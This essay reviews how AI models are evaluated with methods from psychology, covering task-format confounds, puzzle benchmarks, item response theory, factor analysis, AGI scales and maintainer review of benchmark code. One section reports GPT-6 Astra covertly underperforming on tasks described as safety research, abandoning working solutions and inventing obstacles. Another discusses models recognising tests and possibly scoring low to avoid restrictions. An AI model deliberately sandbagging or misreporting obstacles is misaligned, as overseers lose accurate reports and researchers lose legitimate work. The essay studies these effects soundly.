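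A small difference in instructions can make a model look worse at a task than it is. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked several models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. They concluded that the models tended to say yes and failed to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) noted that people had pressed one of two keys, but the models had written free answers that the researchers then classified. When they gave the models the same prompt that people had seen, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. Two older models stayed near chance, so the mismatch had not caused all of the failures.

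The same team also paired each sentence with a matching grammatical or ungrammatical one and compared the probabilities the models gave them. The models scored at or near 100% on every construction except centre embedding, in which clauses nest inside each other. People got only 47.1% of those sentences right. On some other items, the supposed errors may not have been errors. For example, 43% of people accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as ungrammatical.

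Dentella and two colleagues replied that applying different standards to people and models overestimates AI performance. This is a fair criticism of comparing models' probabilities with people's key presses. It doesn't apply to the rerun that gave people and models the same instructions, which is the better evidence about GPT-4.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known recent argument over auxiliary demands concerns a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom, sits on the first of three pegs. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the solver first moves the top n − 1 out of the way, then moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 discs back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, this gives

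M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 31 moves with five discs, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. A researcher can therefore make the puzzle longer by adding discs, without changing the rules.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but once the puzzles passed a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight discs.

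Two further findings seemed to count against the models. They failed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle. They also did badly on much shorter problems. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Claude could solve the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but not a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers concluded that reasoning models don't develop general problem-solving abilities.

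### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blaming the design of the tests. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, but Lawsen ran the experiments and found its most damaging point, which was that the study had marked models as failing river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. The crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people.

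Lawsen also argued that the solutions for taller towers were too long for the models to write out. A move takes about ten tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), so with a limit of 64,000 tokens a model can list the moves for 12 discs but not 13. Some models had written that they were stopping early to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked models to write a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several did so with very high accuracy, though he ran only a few trials.

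The first point is correct. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues kept only river crossings with fewer than six pairs, and noted that most models already failed at three. The argument about output limits is weaker. The list of moves for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of the 255, and an attempt to save space would not explain an illegal move at that point.

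The programs also don't show whether the models can work out a method themselves. Asking for a program means a model doesn't have to write thousands of moves, but a standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi is probably in the training data many times over, so the model could write it from memory. Testing whether it can work out a method would require a new puzzle with no published program.

### How small errors add up

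A sudden collapse in a model's score can look like the loss of an ability even when the ability hasn't changed. If errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right is the accuracy per step raised to the number of steps, so it falls as problems get longer, as with the longer word problems in GSM-Symbolic.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
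| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99% of the time seems to collapse between five and eight discs, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. A person reciting a thousand moves would also make a mistake eventually, but Shojaee and colleagues didn't test people.

A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results, however. If a model made an error about once every 40 moves, as the eight-disc results suggest, it would solve the five-disc tower only 46% of the time, but Claude solved it nearly every time. Either moves are harder to get right when there are more discs to keep track of, or Claude had already learned the shorter solution. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 without the usual randomness in its choice of words, and it still failed at eight discs. Random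 sampling was therefore not the main cause, though a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

### Later tests

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, so that no answer had to be long. Gemini still began to fail at about eight discs, so the length of a single answer was not the only obstacle. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved discs back and forth without making progress.

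The results for River Crossing were very different, and the number of moves was a poor guide to how hard a puzzle was. Once the team used only solvable puzzles, Gemini had little trouble with a boat for two, and with a boat for four it reliably took 100 pairs across. That takes nearly 200 crossings, but they follow a simple routine in which one pair ferries the others. Gemini struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

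The effect persists in newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy again dropped sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than 50%. The researchers had predicted that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were genuinely reasoning and collapse if they were matching patterns. But under the formula for accumulating errors, which their paper uses, a constant error rate also produces a steep fall, so the steepness alone doesn't show whether the models were reasoning or matching patterns.

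A cleaner test gives the model a correct start and asks only for the next step, so that earlier mistakes can't add up. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio did this in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), using randomly generated logical formulas that were very unlikely to be in the training data. The model received the first g terms of a formula and some new data, from which it had to find the next term. As g grew, the models became much worse at this single step, and small models failed at lower values of g than frontier models. When the models could write and run code, their performance did not collapse.

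This is stronger evidence of a real limit than the towers provide. To find the next term, a model has to work out the effect of all the earlier terms on every example and remove it, so each step takes more calculation as g increases. Since code made the difference, the models could evidently specify the calculation but not carry it out reliably in text. Unlike the tower, the formulas had no ready-made solution for the models to remember.

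Whether this counts as an auxiliary demand depends on the construct. If a researcher wants to measure how well a model can carry out a long procedure without help, keeping track of the steps is part of the ability, and the failures are genuine. If the researcher wants to measure whether the model can find a way to solve a problem, a long list of moves is mostly an obstacle. Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which the teacher wants to know whether students can integrate by hand. The comparison justifies the ban for claims about carrying out a procedure without help, but it doesn't justify concluding that a model cannot reason because it failed at bookkeeping.

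### Effort

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, even though they had plenty of room to write more. It is hard to know whether a model that does this has reached its limit or could have continued, just as it is hard for psychologists to know whether a person who does badly on a test lacks the ability or didn't try.

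In *Role of Test Motivation in Intelligence Testing* (2011), Angela Duckworth and colleagues combined earlier experiments in which some people were rewarded for doing well on IQ tests. Rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or almost ten IQ points. Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac (2022) found a much smaller effect in three experiments with adults, equivalent to about 2.5 points. Motivation probably matters less than the first figure suggests, at least for ordinary adults who have agreed to take a test.

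The way a task was described had a large effect on one recent model's score. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks described as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks described as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap. Staff had also seen GPT-6 abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

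Because the tasks were matched, a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the gap. Someone who saw only the safety results would have underestimated what GPT-6 could do by more than a third. Even the 16% is only a lower bound, since nobody knows whether the model was doing its best on the other tasks. OpenAI found that the drop was correlated with signs of ethical doubt about the work, but it did not find the exact cause.

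The comparison with human motivation is limited because a reward gives people a general reason to try harder, while GPT-6's results depended on what the work was for. A researcher therefore can't assume that a model that tries hard on one test will try hard on another. This dependence also makes low scores on tests of dangerous abilities less reassuring, because a model may have been trained to avoid those tasks. Researchers can see when a model refuses a task, but OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed GPT-6's poor work.

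### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means it would rate a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation 83% of the time. People scored 0.92.

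These figures show how well a model can recognise a test when asked, but not how often it considers unprompted whether it is being tested. Researchers estimate that by looking for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning. According to the news site Transformer, GPT-6 Astra made many more such remarks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The true difference may be larger, because GPT-6 puts less of its reasoning into words. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that had early access to the model, concluded that this limited what its own tests could show.

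A model that recognises a test may score higher, lower or the same as it otherwise would. It might try harder, as students usually do in exams, and its score would then overstate how well it does in ordinary use. But a model that expected a high score to bring restrictions would have a reason to do badly. To find out which way the effect goes, a researcher can give the model matched tasks that differ only in how much they look like a test, much as OpenAI changed only the stated purpose of the research. If the scores differ, the higher one is the better estimate of what the model can do, while the score on the more realistic tasks better predicts how it will behave in ordinary use.

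## Can tests written for people be given to models?

Many intelligence tests include digit span, a task in which people repeat a list of digits in the original order or backwards. Hardly anyone needs to recite digits backwards in daily life, but psychologists keep the task because people who do well on it also tend to do well on tests of reasoning and other abilities. A score therefore gives psychologists some evidence about abilities they haven't measured. Professional exams rely on similar links. The bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass to practise, covers only a small part of a lawyer's work, but someone who can answer its questions has usually spent years reading cases and knows not to invent them.

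A model can do well on an exam without having the other abilities we would expect of a person with the same score. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) discusses the high scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on the bar exam and the Graduate Record Exam. She warns that the test questions may have been in the training data, and that a model may not be able to apply what it knows to new questions, although we assume a person can. A business professor gave ChatGPT an A+ for its answer to an exam question, but when Mitchell tested the same concept in different words, its answer was incoherent. Few students would earn an A+ and then fail in that way, though this was a single question put to a model that is now very old.

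In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) warn that reports of models passing the bar exam encourage misplaced trust. They mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by an AI system. The exam score may be accurate, since a model can know a lot of law and still invent a citation, but the incident shows that we can infer less about a model from a pass than we can about a person.

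### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory describes how a test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty together determine the chance of a correct answer. A basic version is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where

- θ is the test-taker's ability, usually on a scale where the average person is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
- b is the item's difficulty, which is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of getting it right.
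- a is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability near that point.

On an item with b = 1 and a = 1.5, an average person (θ = 0) has an 18% chance of answering correctly, someone at θ = 1 has a 50% chance, and someone at θ = 2 has an 82% chance. If a is only 0.5, the chances are 38%, 50% and 62%, so the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones less well.

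To calibrate a test, psychologists give the items to a large sample of people and use software to estimate a and b for each item. They can then estimate a new person's ability from any reasonable selection of the items, and compare people who answered different questions. This works only if a and b are the same for the new person as for the people in the sample.

The formula also shows why exams for people leave out very easy questions. The information an item provides about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is 0.25a² when the test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly but only about 0.01a² when the chance is 99%. But models sometimes fail questions that every human candidate would get right, and a test without such questions can't reveal those failures. Google DeepMind launched a benchmark of 544 simple prompts in November 2026 to look for them. It checks whether leading models can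 answer everyday questions correctly every time, rather than just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

### When equal totals mean different things

In these terms, a test has measurement invariance across people and models if the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability:

P(correct | θ, group) = P(correct | θ)

Every item must then have the same a and b in both groups. One group may still be more able than the other and score higher, but invariance requires a person and a model of equal ability to have the same chance of answering each item correctly.

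Digit span seems to break this rule. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models and compared the results with published human data. The models did much better than people at repeating nine digits in order, and much worse at reversing three. The last column of the table shows the average score each group would get on a test with 45 nine-digit lists to repeat and 55 three-digit lists to reverse.

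| | Nine digits, in order | Three digits, backwards | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.7% | 96.1% | 67.6 |
| Models | 75.0% | 61.1% | 67.4 |

People and models have almost equal totals, but a person with this score can nearly always reverse three digits, while a model with the same score fails to do so more than a third of the time. The models would score higher than people if the test had more long lists, and lower if it had more short ones.

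No single value of θ in the formula can describe the average model on the human scale. If we treat each group's average as one test-taker and set a = 1, and θ = 0 for people, the long lists have a difficulty of 0.72 and the short ones −3.20. A model would then need an ability of 1.82, far above the human average, to get 75.0% of the long lists right, but −2.75, far below that average, to get only 61.1% of the short ones right. Other positive values of a would change the sizes of these two abilities but not their signs.

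This is partly because the task was not really the same for models as for people. The digits stayed in the model's input while it answered, so repeating them only meant copying. Hou and colleagues therefore don't treat the results as estimates of memory capacity. Most of the models were also small, and 51 of the 54 answered without reasoning first. Among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, reversing the digits added much less difficulty, and only five showed a larger effect than people did. The study did not test the leading commercial models, which may well handle both lists easily.

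### Do human tests measure the same things in models?

Similar average scores are poor evidence of invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in models as in people. Sühr and colleagues give an example from personality testing, where people rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5. Some statements are scored in reverse, so agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers a person's extraversion score. If half the statements are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other, for an average of 3. In one human sample, the averages for the five main traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would look like a typical person even though it ignored what the statements said.

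A better check is whether each item relates to the underlying trait in the same way in models as in people. Sühr and colleagues ran a personality questionnaire 100 times on GPT-4 and compared the loadings, which measure how strongly each item is related to a trait, with those from 470 people. A statement about being inventive, meant to measure open-mindedness, had a loading of .60 on that trait in people and .25 in GPT-4. Squaring these loadings shows that the trait explained 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's.

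In this experiment, Sühr and colleagues treated 100 runs of one model as if they were 100 people, which they admit is debatable. The runs differ because the model picks its words partly at random, so the differences are more like one person's slips than like differences in character. GPT-4 also gave the same answer in every run to 18 of the 60 statements, which had to be left out. The result is a good reason not to attribute a human personality to GPT-4 based on this questionnaire, but it is weak evidence about tests of ability.

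Hou and colleagues' data are more useful because they come from many models. Digit span and n-back are both standard tests of working memory. In n-back, people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter two or three places earlier. Scores on the two tasks correlated at .317 among 345 people but only .076 among the models. The models' scores were highly reliable, so noise doesn't explain the low correlation. But when the researchers compared the whole pattern of correlations in the two groups, they couldn't rule out chance as the explanation for the difference.

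They also sorted the 13 tasks into five groups, such as working memory and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). If these groups reflected real abilities in models, a model's score on each task should have been easier to predict with its scores on the rest of the group. Those scores did not reliably improve the predictions, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. A simulation suggested that the method would usually have detected groups as distinct as those in people.

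A betting task shows most clearly that a test can measure one thing in people and another in models. People sorted strings of letters by whether the strings followed a hidden grammar, and bet one or two sweets on each answer. A person who feels sure tends to bet more, so the bets measure confidence. But 37 of the 54 models tested always made the same bet. One of them, Gemma3 27B, sorted 86.7% of the strings correctly and bet low every time. The researchers then reran the task with the bets labelled A and B, and swapped the labels halfway through so that each letter stood for both amounts. Of the 51 models in the rerun, 30 picked the same letter at least 90% of the time, so their bets mostly measured a preference for a letter.

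The models had some information about when they were right, but a test that measured only their bets or stated confidence would have underestimated it. On a set of general-knowledge questions, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of .573 for the models and .714 for people, where .5 is chance. The probabilities that the models gave to the possible answers scored .705, almost the same as the score for people.

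### Should models have their own tests?

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests to measure traits in AI systems. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead. They want researchers to identify how models actually differ, write test items for those differences, calibrate the items on a sample of models and check that the scores predict behaviour.

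They acknowledge that this advice is difficult to follow. It isn't clear whether to measure a model on its own or with a particular prompt, or what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals. Models also change so quickly that a calibration may be out of date by the time it is finished.

A test made for AI can also fail to be invariant across models. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, according to Sühr and colleagues. A model that improves by ten percentage points gains about 176 correct answers in law but only about 30 in chemistry. If developers train one model heavily on law, its total score will rise much more than its general ability.

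Chollet's argument about built-in knowledge also applies to human intelligence tests, because developers can program a general solution to the test tasks into a system. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he recommends using the methods of psychological testing to design new tests instead.

These are strong arguments against giving a model an IQ. A person with an IQ of 120 scored higher than about 91% of people of the same age and is likely to do well at many things the test left out. For a model, the same IQ would support only the comparison of scores. Human tests are still useful, because researchers can find out whether a model can reverse three digits or answer questions about law without establishing measurement invariance. They can also adapt the control conditions developed for human tests over decades, as they did with the false-belief task.

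Sühr and colleagues also accept that benchmarks can rank models without measuring any trait. When other researchers recreated two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues add that such rankings are stable only if the models were trained on the same data, which is rarely true of commercial language models and never true of a model and a person.

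### Is there a general factor in models?

Factor analysis uses the correlations between tests to estimate the hidden abilities, or factors, behind the scores. If a single factor explains the correlations, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings, which are each test's correlation with the factor. For example, three tests with loadings of .9, .8 and .7 should have pairwise correlations of .72, .63 and .56. If some tests correlate more strongly than this, they probably share a further factor.

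Psychologists used factor analysis to argue for general intelligence in people, and researchers have since applied it to language models. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models' scores, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac reported a single dominant factor, which they called "Artificial General Ability". The two studies used different models and tests, so their results don't have to agree.

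Neither result shows that models have anything like human general intelligence, because differences in model size could produce the same correlations. Among children aged four to sixteen, vocabulary, arithmetic skill and shoe size would all correlate strongly, because all three increase with age. This is why intelligence tests compare children with others of the same age. Models vary in size even more than these children vary in age, and larger models do better on almost everything.

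The effect can be large enough to explain the published figures. If every test correlates .85 with the logarithm of a model's size, and the tests have nothing else in common, any two of them will correlate

.85 × .85 ≈ .72

Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of .73. This doesn't prove that size was the cause, but it shows that such a high correlation can arise without any further general ability.

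Newer data suggest that model size explains only part of the common factor. In Hou and colleagues' study, the strongest common dimension accounted for 39% of the variation in the models' scores and correlated .80 with the logarithm of size. After the researchers removed the effect of size from every task, the strongest dimension still accounted for 27%. This remaining dimension could reflect a general ability, or other differences between models, such as how much text they were trained on.

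Kearns tries to separate size from ability within one statistical model. Ordinary factor models leave size out. Computer scientists have instead used scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size, but their versions leave out measurement error and can mistake the quirks of a benchmark for an ability. In Kearns's version, size affects a model's abilities, and the abilities affect its scores, with some error:

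size → abilities → scores

He fitted this model to results from a public leaderboard of open models. His model described the data better than an ordinary factor model with the same purpose, and the dominant factor that had correlated with the open models' size disappeared.

Differences due to size can still be real differences in ability. A twelve-year-old is better at arithmetic than a six-year-old, and a large model may reason better because it is large. Removing the effect of size can therefore remove some of the ability that a researcher wanted to measure. But the remaining factors can explain things that the parameter count doesn't, such as why two models of the same size have different strengths.

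### Two profiles of human abilities

Researchers can compare a model with people one ability at a time. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive abilities. The paper describes tasks for ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, so a total of 100% means AGI.

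| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's scores on separate abilities are more informative than its total. It got full marks in mathematics but none for storing memories, which included tasks such as recalling a conversation from the day before. A person with that combination would be very unusual. Some of the gaps have probably closed since then. GPT-5 got no credit for working out unstated rules from feedback, but GPT-6 has learned unfamiliar games that way in fewer actions than people needed.

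The total depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, and that a system could reach 90% while having no long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explores averages that penalise uneven profiles. If xᵢ is the score on ability i as a fraction of the maximum, such an average has the form

((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

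With p = 1, the total is the ordinary average of the scores, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With p = 0.5 it gets 49%, and as p approaches 0 its total falls to 0%, because one of its scores is zero. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory doesn't determine which value of p is right. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly argues that the theory originated independently of AI, but that researchers choose how to adapt the tests and what weights to use, and should disclose those choices.

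A deeper problem with using human categories is that the theory groups tasks by how people's scores correlate, and models' scores may not correlate in the same way. If digit span and n-back hardly correlate in models, a "working memory" score based on a few tasks is a poor guide to how a model will do on other working-memory tasks.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a different set of ten abilities to test. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Many private tasks in different formats would test each ability, and an independent group would check the tasks and results.

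The two proposals treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long inputs as workarounds that hide a model's poor memory. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the parts. A model that keeps notes in a file might earn credit for memory under Burnell's proposal but not under Hendrycks's.

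They also set different standards. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks that anyone can grade by hand, and a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person rather than a typical graduate. Burnell and colleagues would give the system and a large sample of adults the same tasks, then report the percentage of adults it beats on each ability. They suggest that a system below the human median on even one ability has significant weaknesses. But most people are below the median on at least one ability. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of abilities correlates .5, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten abilities.

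The DeepMind paper contains no results for real systems, and the profiles it shows are hypothetical. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes the winning entry in executive functions, a set of simple games whose goals or rules changed partway through. In one game, the player could gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that would produce them automatically. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake but kept building.

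The five people who tried the games found them trivial. But zxsimon admits that nobody has shown that success in these games predicts success at real work, and wonders whether the results reflect the models' full ability. The games reveal some failures that a human exam would miss, but they don't provide a profile of any model's abilities.

### What a human baseline requires

Five successful testers are too few to show that a task is easy for people. Even if 45% of people would fail, five people chosen at random would all succeed about 5% of the time. A small group of friends or colleagues is also unlikely to be a random sample.

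Burnell and colleagues recommend comparing models with a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The choice of comparison group can change the conclusion. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compared models with three groups of people and found that the models beat all three on nine of 13 cognitive functions, though they lagged in metacognition and self-awareness. The high-school students did worst of the three groups on social and situational awareness, so the models would have looked better on both if the study had tested only those students. On the bar exam, the usual comparison group is people who have studied law, so a model that scores at their average is far above the average adult.

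People and models should also get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and access to tools. Hou and colleagues gave their text versions only to models. People had done the original tasks, where they couldn't see the digits while answering, so some of the differences the study found may come from the format. If people could see the digits too, they would probably repeat nine of them almost perfectly, and the models' advantage on that task would disappear.

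The human baseline should include the spread of scores as well as the average. A model scoring five points below the average may still beat 40% of people if human scores vary widely, or almost nobody if they are tightly clustered. The model's score should also have a margin of error.

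## Do test scores predict performance outside the test?

A company can't tell from a human baseline how many tax forms a model will fill in correctly. To establish criterion validity, someone has to compare systems' test scores with how accurately those systems fill in the forms. The comparison should include systems and tasks that weren't used to design the test, because a correlation found only among those that were may not hold for new ones.

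A test score may predict how models rank on a real task, how well each one does, or both. If the task is filling in forms, the score predicts the ranking when models with higher scores fill in more forms correctly. It predicts how well a model does only if someone can estimate from a score of 80% roughly what share of the forms that model will get right. The ranking is enough for a company choosing between two models, but a company deciding whether to stop checking the forms needs that estimate.

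### Rating what an item demands

An average score does little to predict success on a single item. If we know only that a model scores 80% on a benchmark, our best guess is an 80% chance of success on every item, whether easy or hard. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to improve on this by measuring items and models on the same scales.

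Eighteen scales measure what an item demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, and a rubric describes each level with three example items. A separate measure gives the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

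GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a level for each item, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of .86 with theirs. This suggests that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as people do. It doesn't show that the ratings capture what makes items hard for a model, which has to be tested by how well they predict the model's success.

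The ratings also revealed problems with some benchmarks. One set of civil service exam questions was supposed to measure logical reasoning but also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time had items of nearly the same difficulty, so they could hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one.

### From ratings to a prediction

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues took the items on which no other demand was higher, calculated the model's success rate at each level, and fitted a curve much like the one in item response theory. In simplified form, the item's rated demand d takes the place of its difficulty b:

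P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(a(d − θ)))

This method rates an item's difficulty from the item's content, whereas item response theory estimates it from how other test-takers did. The method can therefore rate items that nobody has tried, and a model's estimated ability doesn't change when researchers add other models to the comparison.

For example, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and got 62% of the items used for that estimate right. If the researchers had included each of the hardest items 500 times, its accuracy would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

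Here is an invented item: "A kilogram of gallium at its melting point takes 80 kilojoules to melt. How long would a 2-kilowatt heater take to melt 3 kilograms?" The answer is 120 seconds. In a second version, the first sentence is missing, so the solver has to know the figure. The ratings might be:

| Demand | With the figure | Without the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 2 |
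| Knowledge of natural sciences | 1 | 4 |
| Verbal comprehension | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a model has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 3.0 in the natural sciences, and the steepness of the curve, a, is 1.5 for both. If the model is given the figure, the highest demand is quantitative reasoning, at level 2, and its chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(1.5 × (2 − 4.5))), or 98%. If it isn't, the highest demand is knowledge of the natural sciences, at level 4, and its chance is 1/(1 + exp(1.5 × (4 − 3))), or 18%. Given this profile, one remedy may be to let the model look up the figure.

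Looking only at the highest demand is a rough method. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (a program that averages many decision trees) to estimate each model's chance of success from all 19 ratings. They compared it with two programs that predicted success from the text of the question. One was a fine-tuned language model, and the other used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words).

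The table shows how often each method assigned a higher probability of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. The figures are averages over 15 models, with more weight given to the more accurate ones. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
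| Embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Average accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The fine-tuned language model did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but training it took 300 hours for each model, compared with four seconds for the random forest. The ratings did clearly better on new benchmarks, probably because a description like "this item needs a lot of chemistry" keeps its meaning across benchmarks more reliably than a particular wording does. Even on new benchmarks, predicted and actual success rates differed by about four percentage points on average.

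The method worked less well for the strongest models. On new benchmarks, the figure was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for o1, the best model in the study. Few items were hard enough to make o1 fail, so the random forest had few failures to learn from. Current models are far stronger than o1 and would need harder items. Zhou and colleagues suggest a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

A new model also has to take the test before anyone can predict its results, although in this study a much smaller selection of items gave nearly the same ability profiles. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same scales to choose small sets of items that are cheaper to run. More importantly, the new tasks in the first study were still benchmark items with stored answers. Predicting success on them is a necessary step towards predicting success at work, where someone judges the result.

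### Would maintainers accept the code?

On SWE-bench Verified, a fix only has to pass the hidden tests. In a real project, maintainers also consider whether a fix is readable and follows the project's conventions before they accept it. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes written by AI models.

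The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written a fix. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24 points below the models' scores on the automated tests, compared with 35 points below without the adjustment.

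With only 47 human fixes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. METR's averages then imply a gap of about 16 to 30 points, so it is real but its size is uncertain. Maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style. They rejected others because the fix broke other code or didn't solve the problem, which means the tests had missed actual errors.

The models had one attempt each, while a human developer usually gets comments from the maintainers and revises the fix. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The benchmark score overstated how many of their first attempts a project could use, but the study didn't measure how many fixes would be acceptable after the models revised them in response to comments.

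The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. A LessWrong discussion, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, objects that the study therefore misses a noticeable jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The objection matters most for METR's other finding, that acceptance by maintainers rose more slowly than benchmark scores. METR calls the evidence for this finding weak, and the difference was not significant when METR counted only models that were the best of their time.

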